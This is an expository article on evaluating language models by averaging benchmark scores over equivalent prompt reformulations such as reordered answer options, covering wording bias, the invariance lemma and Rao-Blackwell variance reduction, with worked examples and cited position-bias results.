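# Averaging benchmark scores over equivalent reformulations of the prompt: variance reduction and bias

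## What does a benchmark score averaged over reformulations estimate?

A benchmark for language models is a collection of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. The score also depends on how the questions are worded, so some evaluators put each question to the model in several equivalent forms and report the average. Averaging usually makes the score less variable, but whether the average is the right number to report depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

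*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives an example question from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used test of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. The question asks which condition is not allowed in an SR latch, a simple memory circuit, when it is built from NOR gates. The circuit has two inputs, S and R, and the options are the four ways of setting them to 0 or 1, from both at 0 (option A) to both at 1 (option D, the correct answer). An evaluator can swap D with each of the other options in turn to get three more forms of the question, with the right answer at A, B or C. Anyone who understands the circuit should find all four forms equally easy.

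Zheng and colleagues made this kind of change to the whole test, moving every correct answer to A, then to B, C and D in turn. The table shows the percentage of questions that four of their six models answered correctly in each run. The last column is the mean of the four runs.

| Model | As published | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 53.4 |
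| vicuna-v1.3-33B | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 | 57.2 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 | 50.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 | 67.2 |

llama-30B loses 27 points when the right answers move from A to D, and falcon-inst-40B gains 31 from the same move. These are old models, weak by present standards. The last column is the surprising one. For all six models the mean of the four runs lies within about a point of the score on the test as published, even though position mattered a great deal. There is a reason for this, and it does not carry over to every kind of rewording.

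### From one prompt to several

Until recently, hardly any benchmarks averaged scores over reformulations of the prompt. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out that MMLU, BIG-bench (a large collaborative set of tasks) and Stanford's HELM suite each used a single instruction template per task. The one exception it gives is LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks whose makers averaged scores over three templates.

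Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to differences between three programs for running MMLU. LLaMA-65B scored 0.637 with HELM's code, 0.636 with the original code and 0.488 with the leaderboard's. The prompts differed slightly, in details such as a line naming the subject, the word "Question:" and the word "Choices:". The programs also scored answers differently. The leaderboard's code compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together, while the original compared only the letters. Because the scoring differed too, the episode is poor evidence about the effect of wording, but it is good evidence that "MMLU score" did not refer to a single quantity.

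In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting, such as separators, spacing and capital letters, and moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. That was an extreme case, but across 53 tasks, with ten randomly chosen formats for each, the median gap between the best and worst format was still 7.5 points. Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions and found, over about 6.5 million test instances, that both scores and rankings shifted. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found that changes to MMLU as small as new symbols for the answer options moved models by up to eight places in a ranking of eleven.

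Mizrahi and colleagues called for evaluation over many prompts, with different summary measures for different users. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) instead used one simple standard prompt for every model and made all prompts and predictions open to inspection. Standardisation stops developers from choosing a prompt that favours their own model, but the shared prompt can still favour some models over others, because Sclar and colleagues had found that a format's effect on one model only weakly predicts its effect on another.

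Evaluation practice has been slow to change despite these measurements and calls for change. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) observed that papers rarely report more than one number per benchmark, and *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) still describes one fixed wording per question as the norm. The effect of changing the prompt can also be small. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tried four prompts on MMLU questions, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%.

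### The original wording or the average wording

An *item* is one underlying question with its correct answer, regardless of wording. The *original wording* is the single form the benchmark publishes, and a *reformulation* is another form meant to keep the meaning and the answer. If x is a prompt and g is a change, such as "swap options A and D", then gx is the changed prompt.

The model's score on prompt x is f(x), which ranges from 0 to 1. When a model picks its words partly at random, f(x) is its probability of answering correctly, and its answers to the same prompt can vary. This variation is called *decoding noise*. Having the model always pick the most likely word does not quite remove it. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, repeated runs with this setting still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

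The *orbit average* f̄(x) is the mean of f over a stated set of forms of the item, normally including the original. (In mathematics, the orbit of x is everything that a group of reversible changes can turn x into.) Suppose a model's chance of getting the latch question right is 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 or 0.4 when the answer is at A, B, C or D, respectively. Then f̄ is 0.65, while f for the original, which has the answer at D, is 0.4.

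An *estimator* is a rule for turning results into a guess at an unknown quantity, called the target. Its *bias* is the average guess over many imagined repeats of the whole evaluation, minus the target. Its *variance* is the mean squared distance of those guesses from their average. *Mean squared error*, the usual measure of overall error, is the squared bias plus the variance. For example, an estimator with a bias of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1 (mean squared error 4 + 1 = 5) does slightly worse than an unbiased one with a standard deviation of 2 (0 + 4 = 4).

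Bias is defined only relative to the quantity being estimated, and here there are two candidates. Let X be the original wording of a randomly drawn item, and let E denote the average over such draws.

- Original-wording target: E[f(X)], the model's expected score on items as the benchmark words them.
- Average-wording target: E[f̄(X)], its expected score on items worded at random from the stated set.

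The second minus the first is the *wording bias*, b.

The figures for llama-30B show how much the choice can matter. If MMLU's editors had put every correct answer at A, the model would have scored 68.2 in the original wording and averaged 53.4 over the four positions. That average is an unbiased estimate of performance with the answer in a random position, but it underestimates the score on the published test by 14.8 points, and adding more questions of the same kind would not reduce the gap.

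Faghih and colleagues argue that the average over wordings is the better target. They call a model's chance of success over equivalent wordings the "accessibility" of a question, and its mean over questions is the average-wording target. People phrase the same request in many ways, and the published wording can be a bad guide to the rest. For the median model, the result on the original wording went against the majority of rewordings on 11.3% of questions in MMLU and 15.3% in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. At the level of whole tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found that Alpaca-13B did better on the original instructions than on the average paraphrase, by more than one standard deviation, in 7 of 10 LMENTRY tasks.

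The case for averaging over rewordings is good, but the quantity being estimated depends on which rewordings the evaluator chooses. Two evaluators with different paraphrases are estimating different quantities, and neither set necessarily resembles what users type. Faghih and colleagues, for example, had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write theirs. Everyone can find the original wording, even if it may be arbitrary, and it is the only useful target for an evaluator who wants to check a published score.

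### These items, or items like them

The quantity being estimated also depends on which questions the score is meant to cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the fixed questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all potential questions similar to them.

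The two can have the same point estimate and still need different error bars. The common method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. For N right-or-wrong answers and a score of S, the standard error is √(S(1−S)/N). Madaan and colleagues multiply this by 1.96 to get a 95% interval. For the small models they trained, the intervals averaged about ±0.7 points on MMLU and ±8.3 points on COPA, which has only 100 questions.

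If a model always gets the same 80 questions out of 100 right, the formula gives ±7.8 points. That interval is sensible for generalized accuracy, since another hundred questions might have been harder, but it makes no sense for benchmark accuracy, because the model scores 80 on these questions every time. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, shows the same problem with real models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The simple formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

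The precision gained by asking each question several times also depends on how the variance splits within and between questions. NIST compares two tasks on which the tested models averaged about 83%. On "Penguins in a Table", word problems about small tables, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more from one question to the next than on "Formal Fallacies", where they had to judge whether arguments were valid. Repeating each question therefore improves precision more on "Formal Fallacies".

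Messing documents the opposite mistake, intervals that are too narrow for the claim readers will take from them. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents at the command line, the published intervals reflect only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separate 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Messing's intervals add uncertainty about the tasks and about the software that runs the agents, and they separate none of the pairs. The narrow intervals are defensible for a claim about those 89 tasks run in that way, but few people interpret a leaderboard that narrowly.

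The choice of items and the choice of wording cross, which makes four possible targets.

| | These n items | The population of items |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | mean of f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) | E[f(X)] |
| Average wording | mean of f̄(x₁), …, f̄(xₙ) | E[f̄(X)] |

Reformulating can move an evaluator down a row but never across a column. Ten wordings each of 100 items are still only 100 items.

### Three things called invariance

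Writers on this subject often say that a prompt change "leaves things invariant", and they mean at least three different things by it.

*Answer preservation* means that the correct answer stays the same, and it determines whether a reformulated prompt still tests the same item. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) gives the standard example of failure from image recognition, where a handwritten 6 becomes a 9 if rotated far enough. Similarly, a multiple-choice option that reads "Both A and B" changes its meaning when the options change order. Alzahrani and colleagues rewrote such options by hand in three MMLU subjects before shuffling, and accuracy still changed by anything from −8.3 to +6.0 points across their eleven models, so broken questions did not explain all of the changes.

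A reformulation that keeps the correct answer may not be a fair test, either. Messing also requires the answer format and the scoring to stay fixed, and dropped a fifth MMLU prompt because it left out the instruction to reply with a letter. Its correct answers were the same, but many replies ran on until the length limit cut them off.

*Distributional invariance* means that reformulated items have the same probability distribution as original ones, that is, gX has the distribution of X for every change g in the set. Whether it holds depends only on the items and the changes, not on the model. In *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, a theory of training on altered copies of the data, Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) prove that under this condition f(X) and f̄(X) have the same mean for any f. The two population targets are then equal, so the bias b is zero.

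That explains the last column of the first table. MMLU's correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the four letters, so moving them around produces a test much like the original. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the correct answers in its test of teaching knowledge are also roughly balanced over the letters, and that single-run scores are very close to the averages over four positions.

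Human annotators agreed with Faghih and colleagues' equivalence checks on 97% to 98% of pairs, which is strong evidence that the paraphrases preserve the answers. It is not evidence that GPT-4.1-mini's paraphrases read like the original questions, and the two sets would probably be easy to tell apart.

*Model invariance* means that the model scores the same on every form of an item, f(gx) = f(x). A model that follows the right answer from D to A is invariant in this sense, because its score stays the same even though its letter changes. Model invariance determines how much averaging can help, since a model that scores the same on every form has no variation between wordings to average away. Bouyahia and colleagues define invariant functions and then invariant distributions, which are easy to confuse. The first and third senses are also easy to confuse. CheckList, a method for testing language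 software introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), includes an "invariance test". *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes this test as making a label-preserving change and expecting the same prediction. It tests the model, on the assumption that the change preserves the answer. A failure doesn't show whether averaging would shift the benchmark score.

llama-30B fails model invariance by 27 points on MMLU, yet its averaged and published scores differ by 0.3. The reverse can happen too. On a benchmark with every correct answer at A, shuffling the options plainly changes the distribution of items, but a model that ignores position would show no wording bias there. Distributional invariance guarantees that b is zero for every model; a particular model can get there without it.

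## Why does averaging over a symmetry group reduce variance?

Under distributional invariance, averaging leaves the expected score unchanged and reduces the variance by an amount equal to the model's inconsistency between forms of the same item. We can show this with simple arithmetic, using a benchmark with two answer options per question.

### Swapping two options

Suppose every question has two options, one of them right. An evaluator can leave the options in their original order (call this e) or swap them (call this s). The answer key changes to match, so a right answer that was listed first is listed second after a swap.

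Together e and s form a *group*, a set of changes with three properties. The set includes "no change", which is e. Making two changes in a row has the same effect as a single change in the set. For example, swapping twice is the same as e. For each change, the set also contains a change that undoes it, and s undoes itself.

The *orbit* of a question x is the pair {x, sx}. Starting from sx gives the same pair, so the orbit does not depend on which order appears in the published benchmark. Each wording of a question belongs to exactly one orbit.

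To average over a group, an evaluator has to decide how much weight each change gets. The *Haar measure* is the weighting that stays the same when every change in the group is combined with any fixed one. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, describe it as the analogue of the uniform distribution. For a finite group it simply is the uniform distribution, so e and s get one half each:

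f̄(x) = ½ f(x) + ½ f(sx)

The general definition is only needed for infinite groups, such as all rotations of an image. But the even weighting matters, because with 0.9 on e and 0.1 on s, f̄ would depend on which order the evaluator started from and would no longer have one value for each item.

### A worked example

Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. It solves 60% of items in both orders, 30% only when the right answer comes first, and 10% only when the right answer comes second. Suppose also that, within each of these three groups, the answer key has the right answer first for half the items and second for the other half.

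| Kind of item | Share | f, right answer first | f, right answer second | f̄ | Variance within the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in both orders | 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solved only with right answer first | 30% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solved only with right answer second | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With the original wording, the model gets all of the first kind right and half of each of the others, so its expected score is 0.60 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80. Since each score is either 0 or 1, the variance is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16.

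The orbit average is 1 on 60% of items and 0.5 on the other 40%, so its mean is also 0.80. Its variance is the between-orbit variance:

σ_B² = 0.6 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.024 + 0.036 = 0.06

The within-orbit variance is the mean of the last column, weighted by the shares:

σ_W² = 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10

The two add up to the original 0.16. Averaging removes the 0.10 and leaves the 0.06, a 62.5% reduction. With 100 items, the standard error of the benchmark score drops from 4.0 points to about 2.4. The evaluator would need about 267 items to get the same precision from the original wording alone.

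This is the best case for a model with 80% accuracy on two-option questions, because it fails no item in both orders. If it solved 70% of items in both orders, 20% in only one and 10% in neither, its accuracy would still be 80%, but σ_W² would be 0.05 and averaging would cut the variance by only 31%.

### The invariance lemma

Chen and colleagues prove the general result, which they call the invariance lemma. Let G be a group of changes, with its Haar measure, and let X be a randomly drawn item in its original wording. Assume distributional invariance. Then for any score f with finite variance:

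1. f̄(x) is the conditional expectation of f(X), given that X lies in the orbit of x.
2. f̄(X) and f(X) have the same mean.
3. Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E[Var_g f(gX)], where Var_g is the variance over a random change g with the item held fixed. In the notation used here, total variance = σ_B² + σ_W².
4. For any convex function φ, the mean of φ(f̄(X)) is no larger than the mean of φ(f(X)).

A benchmark score lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is finite. The proof below assumes that the group and the population of worded questions are finite, which avoids some technicalities that Chen and colleagues handle.

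**Step 1. f̄ is constant on each orbit.** If x and hx are two forms of the same item, then f̄(hx) is the average of f(ghx) over all g in the group. As g ranges over the group, gh also takes each value in the group exactly once. So f̄(hx) averages the same scores as f̄(x) in a different order, and the two are equal. This step relies on weighting all group members equally.

**Step 2: bring in distributional invariance.** Pick an orbit O, and let 1{X ∈ O} equal 1 if X is in O and 0 otherwise. Since gX has the distribution of X,

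E[f(X) · 1{X ∈ O}] = E[f(gX) · 1{gX ∈ O}].

Every change in the group keeps an item in its orbit, and because the group also contains a change that undoes it, no item can enter an orbit from outside. So gX is in O exactly when X is, and the right-hand side equals E[f(gX) · 1{X ∈ O}].

**Step 3: average over the group.** Step 2 holds for every g, so it also holds for the mean over all g:

E[f(X) · 1{X ∈ O}] = E[f̄(X) · 1{X ∈ O}].

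By step 1, f̄ is constant on O, so the right-hand side is that constant times the probability that X is in O. Dividing both sides by this probability gives part 1 of the lemma, and summing the equation over all orbits gives part 2.

**Step 4: split the variance.** Write μ for the common mean, and split the deviation of a score from it:

f(X) − μ = [f(X) − f̄(X)] + [f̄(X) − μ]

We square both sides and take the mean. The mean square of the second bracket is σ_B². The cross term vanishes because, within any one orbit, the first bracket averages to zero (part 1) and the second is constant.

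The remaining term is the mean square of the first bracket. Since [f(X) − f̄(X)]² is a function of the worded question, by part 2 its mean equals its mean over all forms of each item, which is σ_W². This proves part 3.

Part 4 extends the result to other measures of error. It follows from part 1 and Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. For example, applying part 4 to a whole benchmark score with the function |score − μ| shows that averaging cannot increase the expected absolute error.

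### What comes from Rao and Blackwell

C. R. Rao in 1945 and David Blackwell in 1947 independently found the technique of replacing an estimate with its conditional expectation (Paxton, 2026, *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*). By the Rao-Blackwell theorem, if S is an unbiased estimate and T is a sufficient statistic, then E[S | T] is also unbiased, and its variance is no larger than that of S. A *statistic* is anything calculated from the data, and sufficiency is explained below.

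Paxton's example is a coin with an unknown probability θ of heads. A statistician flips it n times but estimates θ from the first flip alone, as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. This estimate is unbiased and has variance θ(1 − θ). Let T be the total number of heads. Given T, the probability that the first flip was heads is T/n, so the improved estimate is the sample mean, which has variance θ(1 − θ)/n.

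The coin example is also an orbit average, taken over the group of all reorderings of the n flips. Reordering independent flips does not change their joint distribution, so distributional invariance holds, and averaging "the first flip" over all the orders gives the sample mean. A year before Blackwell's paper, Halmos proved a similar result in *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation*, showing that the symmetric unbiased estimate has the least variance.

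For benchmarks, it helps to take the theorem apart, because its conclusions need different assumptions.

In *Conditional Expectation and Unbiased Sequential Estimation*, Blackwell (1947) showed that the conditional expectation of one random quantity given another, T, never has a larger variance than the first quantity. This holds for any T. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) rely on this in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, where they apply the method to language models with a T that need not be sufficient.

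But the conditional expectation may be impossible to calculate. Suppose the statistician conditions the first flip on the second. The flips are independent, so the conditional expectation is θ whatever the second flip shows. This has no bias and no variance, but it is useless as an estimate because calculating it requires knowing θ.

A statistic is *sufficient* if, once its value is known, the distribution of the data no longer depends on the unknown quantity. For benchmarks, the unknown quantity is how common each kind of question is in the population of items. Chen and colleagues point out that the orbit is sufficient under distributional invariance, because once we know which pair {x, sx} an item belongs to, the two orders are equally likely whatever the population. The evaluator can therefore calculate the conditional expectation without knowing the population, by asking the model both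 forms and weighting the results equally.

If the editors had instead put the right answer first in 70% of the items of each kind, the conditional expectation would weight the two orders 0.7 and 0.3, and the evaluator would have to know those weights.

No weighted average of the two forms, with weights that add up to 1, has lower variance than the equally weighted average f̄, because the conditional expectation of every such average given the orbit is f̄. In the worked example, giving 0.9 to the published order and 0.1 to the swapped one leaves a variance of 0.124, about twice the 0.06 that equal weights leave.

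f̄ need not have the lowest variance of all unbiased estimates. Amini and colleagues remark in passing that conditioning on a sufficient statistic gives the minimum variance, but this needs a further condition. It holds if only one unbiased estimate can be built from the sufficient statistic, because conditioning then turns every unbiased estimate into that one, so none can have lower variance. Hoel (1951), in *Conditional Expectation and the Efficiency of Estimates*, proved that the estimate is unique under certain regularity conditions. Statisticians usually prove uniqueness using a property called completeness.

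A benchmark evaluator may well be able to improve on f̄. For instance, an evaluator who knows the average difficulty rating of the whole population can correct the score when the sampled items are harder than average. The corrected score is also an unbiased estimate based on the same orbits, and it often has lower variance.

### Averaging only part of a comparison

The inequality applies to a quantity conditioned as a whole. It can fail when different parts of the quantity are conditioned on different things. Amini and colleagues ran into this problem when estimating the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two language models are, from texts sampled from one of them. Their method splits the estimate into one term per token (a word or piece of a word) and replaces each term with its conditional expectation given the preceding text. They stated that this could never increase the variance.

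Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, give a counterexample with texts two tokens long. The ordinary estimate equals log 2 for every text the first model can produce, so its variance is zero. The terms for the two tokens vary, but their variations cancel. Conditioning smooths out the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the variations no longer cancel, and the variance rises to ¼(log 3)², about 0.30. The counterexample is artificial, and in practice conditioning usually reduces variance. When Re and colleagues reran the original experiment, conditioning cut the standard deviation of single-sample estimates from 3.32 to 2.05. Across all their tests of KL divergence, the variance fell on 98.5% of prompts.

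The same thing can happen when an evaluator compares two models. Suppose models A and B both solve an item only when the right answer comes first. They always get the same score on the published test, so the difference between their scores is always zero. If the evaluator averages A over both orders but takes B's score from the published test, the difference is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 on half the items and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 on the rest. Its mean is still zero, but its variance rises from 0 to 0.25. The lemma covers comparisons, with f as the difference between the two models' scores, if the evaluator averages both models over the same forms.

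### Compared with what?

Without averaging, an evaluator might ask each item in one randomly chosen form or in its original wording. Whether averaging is certain to reduce the variance depends on which of these it replaces.

Take the random form first. The evaluator draws a change G for each item, with equal chances, and records f(GX). For a given item the expected score is f̄(X), by definition. The law of total variance, which splits any variance into a part between cases and a part within them, then gives

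Var f(GX) = Var f̄(X) + E[Var_g f(gX)] = σ_B² + σ_W².

Averaging over all the forms gives the same expected score as asking one at random and reduces the variance by σ_W², however the editors arranged the answer key. This holds even if the changes do not form a group. Chen and colleagues keep the variance identity in the version of their lemma for approximate invariance.

The comparison with the original wording also requires f(X) and f(GX) to have the same variance. Distributional invariance ensures this, because X and GX then have the same distribution. Without that invariance, averaging can increase the variance. Suppose the editors put every right answer first, and a model solves every item in that order but only half of them in the other order. In the original wording, the model scores 1 on every item, so the variance is zero. Its orbit average is 1 on half the items and 0.5 on the rest,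 so the variance is 0.0625. The mean also falls from 1 to 0.75.

Seeing both scores is therefore useful. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models that take images and text, defines an "original accuracy" for the original input order and an "average accuracy" over all valid orders. Average accuracy minus original accuracy estimates the wording bias b.

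These variances apply to generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is measured on a fixed list of n items, so if a model always answers the same prompt in the same way, its score on the original wording has no variance. Averaging that wording with the others then only changes the quantity being estimated. Asking each item in one random form adds variance σ_W²/n, where σ_W² is now the mean over those items, and averaging over every form removes all of it.

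### A consistent model gains nothing

The Rao-Blackwell inequality becomes an equality when the original estimate already depends only on T, which here means that the model is invariant to the reformulations. Then σ_W² is zero, f̄ equals f, and asking every question in both orders doubles the number of queries without adding information.

A second model with 80% accuracy might solve 80% of items in both orders and fail the other 20% in both. Its score in the original wording has a variance of 0.16, the same as for the model in the worked example. All of that variance is between items, so averaging removes none of it. An evaluator therefore cannot predict from accuracy alone how much averaging will help.

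Comparing accuracy across positions is not enough either. In the worked example, the model scores 90% when all the right answers come first and 70% when they all come second. If it instead solved 20% of items only with the right answer first and 20% only with it second, it would score 80% in either position, and a table of accuracy by position would show no sensitivity. But σ_W² would still be 0.10, because the model would be as inconsistent on individual items as before. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction for prompt templates. "Global variance" concerns the average scores of templates, while "local variance" is the variance across templates for each example, averaged over examples. Local variance corresponds to σ_W². The small spread that Messing found between prompts on MMLU is of the global kind.

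An item that the model fails in every form also adds nothing to σ_W². *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* treats this as a defect in a measure of robustness, since a model can look stable by failing consistently. It therefore counts only "solvable" examples, those the model gets right with at least one template. That is sensible for judging how sensitive a model is to wording. But an evaluator predicting how much averaging will reduce variance should keep the items the model always fails, because they are part of the benchmark and their scores do not vary with the wording.

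The relevant variance is also in the scores rather than the answers. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* includes a measure called "invariant predictions", the share of questions on which a model makes the same prediction in every order, whether right or wrong. With two options, this equals the share of items with no within-orbit variance, which is 60% in the worked example. With four options, the two shares can differ, because a model that switches between two wrong answers makes different predictions but scores 0 each time, leaving no variance for averaging to reduce.

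### Sampling some of the forms

Two orders are easy to run in full. Four options have 24 orders and five have 120, so an evaluator may prefer to draw k changes at random for each item and average over those. Chen and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling as a practical approximation to the full average. If the draws are independent, the variance per item is

σ_B² + σ_W²/k,

and for a benchmark score over n independently drawn items the whole expression is divided by n. The reasoning is the same as before. Given the item, the k scores are independent draws with mean f̄(X), so averaging them divides their variance by k. The part that comes from the item itself is common to all k and stays as it is. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) derives a formula of the same form for an average over P prompts with M random draws each: the variance between prompts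 divided by P, plus the mean variance within prompts divided by PM.

For the worked example the formula gives these figures.

| Forms asked per item | Variance per item | Standard error with 100 items, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 random draw | 0.160 | 4.0 |
| 2 random draws | 0.110 | 3.3 |
| 4 random draws | 0.085 | 2.9 |
| 8 random draws | 0.073 | 2.7 |
| Both orders, once each | 0.060 | 2.4 |

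Asking both orders once takes two calls to the model and does better than eight random draws. Independent draws can repeat themselves. With two orders, two draws pick the same one half the time, and the second call is then wasted. If the evaluator draws k different changes from a finite group of m, the variance is

σ_B² + (σ_W²/k) × (m − k)/(m − 1).

The last factor is zero when k equals m, because the evaluator has used every form in the orbit and there is no sampling error. Avoiding repeats matters much less in a large group. With 4 of the 24 orders of a four-option question, the factor is 20/23, so the remaining share of σ_W² falls only from 25% to about 22%. Deliberately choosing forms on which the model's errors tend to offset each other can reduce variance more than choosing forms at random.

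Lyle and colleagues caution that the noise from sampling transformations may offset the variance reduction from averaging. They are discussing neural network training, where the consequences are harder to work out. For a benchmark score under distributional invariance, the formula implies that sampling noise can at most cancel the reduction. This happens at k = 1, where the variance is the same as for the original wording. The variance then falls with each further draw, unless σ_W² is zero.

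All of this assumes that f(x) is known once the evaluator has asked the question. With decoding noise, a single right-or-wrong answer is only a rough reading of f(x), with variance f(x)(1 − f(x)). Let D be the mean of that variance over items and forms. With k independently drawn forms and one answer to each, the variance per item becomes

σ_B² + (σ_W² + D)/k.

Even a perfectly invariant model can seem to benefit from reformulation, because averaging over more calls reduces decoding noise. Asking the original wording the same number of times would reduce that noise just as well. Using each of the m forms in an orbit once leaves a variance of σ_B² + D/m. Adding forms or repeats doesn't reduce the σ_B² term, and only more items can reduce its contribution to the error of the benchmark score.

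## Which prompt changes are exact symmetries?

The invariance lemma requires that the prompt changes form a group and that each change leave the distribution of items the same. Each change must also preserve the correct answer, or the new prompts no longer test the same items. The table shows whether common kinds of prompt change meet these conditions.

| Change | Forms a group? | Keeps the right answer? | Distributional invariance? |
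|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering answer options | Yes | Yes, unless an option refers to the others | Only if the benchmark's own order is random |
| Swapping two responses shown to an AI judge | Yes | Yes | Only if the benchmark's own order is random |
| Renaming variables or people | Yes, if the names trade places | Usually, but some names carry information | Rarely, unless someone drew the names at random |
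| Changing the layout | Yes, for a fixed list of layouts | Usually | No, if the benchmark has a single layout |
| Paraphrasing | No | Usually, for one step | Unlikely |

Most failures are in the last column, and an evaluator can often repair them. For example, a program can shuffle each item's options before any model sees the test, with every order equally likely. Reordering the options again leaves every order equally likely, so distributional invariance holds exactly. This works for any finite group of changes, but the score then describes the shuffled test rather than the published one.

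### Reordering answer options

Four options have 24 orders, and the 24 reorderings form a group. The four rotations, which move every option down by the same number of places and wrap those at the bottom around to the top, also form a group. They put each option in each slot exactly once and need a sixth as many prompts as all 24 reorderings. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a model that picks an option without generating text, used data with this kind of balance, "so any effect we measure belongs to the model".

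Rotating the options doesn't change which one follows which, counting the first as following the last, so the 24 orders split into six orbits of four. A model that reacts to neighbouring options can have a different average on each orbit. But rotations require less of the benchmark, which only has to contain the four rotations of any given order equally often.

Shuffling the options can change which answers are correct when one option refers to the others. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and "None of the above". If a shuffle produces the order Sydney, "None of the above", Canberra, Melbourne, the only option above "None of the above" is Sydney. Sydney is wrong, so "None of the above" is now true and the question has two right answers. Keeping that option last and shuffling the other three avoids the problem, and the six remaining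 orders still form a group. In an option such as "Both A and B", the letters must change whenever the options they refer to move. Alzahrani and colleagues made these changes by hand.

Shuffling options listed in numerical order keeps the right answer but breaks the order. In the SR latch question, for example, the options run from both inputs at 0 to both inputs at 1. If a benchmark always sorts its numerical options, shuffled items have a different distribution from the originals, even if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters.

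Whether this matters in practice depends on the model. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested AI judges that grade text on a five-point scale, and shuffled the order in which the prompt listed the grades. Ten judgements over balanced orders agreed with human graders better than ten in the natural order in 8 of 12 comparisons, and were never detectably worse. The gains came from judges with a strong position bias.

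An even key alone is also not enough when order affects some items more than others. Suppose a two-option test puts the right answer first in its easy half and second in its hard half. A model solves every easy item in either order, but solves hard items only when the right answer comes first. It scores 50% on the test as published and 75% averaged over both orders. The key has to be even within each kind of item, here easy and hard.

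Many answer keys don't spread the right answers evenly across positions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions and found that nearly all the models put the right answer at D too rarely. Llama models tended to favour A, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to favour B. Removing the option letters moved the right answers towards the first position. Anyone who builds a benchmark from such questions should shuffle the options before publishing it.

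### Option order in current models

Zheng and colleagues' 27-point and 31-point swings came from 2023 models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. They moved every right answer in MMLU to A, then to B, C and D in turn, and recorded the gap between the best and worst positions. The table gives that gap in percentage points for five of their eight models, none of which used a separate thinking mode.

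| Model | Direct answer | Told to think step by step | Direct, with 5 worked examples | Step by step, with 5 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

The smallest model Li and colleagues tested has the most position bias, but the other models only weakly support their conclusion that larger models have less. Averaged over the four settings, Qwen3-32B has a gap of 3.8 points, against 4.6 for the far larger DeepSeek-V4. Reasoning before answering has a clearer effect than model size, though not for GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues also describe models with a thinking mode as nearly immune, but they base this on two DeepSeek models, one of which had little position bias to remove.

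English results may not carry over to other languages. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. The Chinese test had 1,425 questions, too many for chance to explain a gap of that size.

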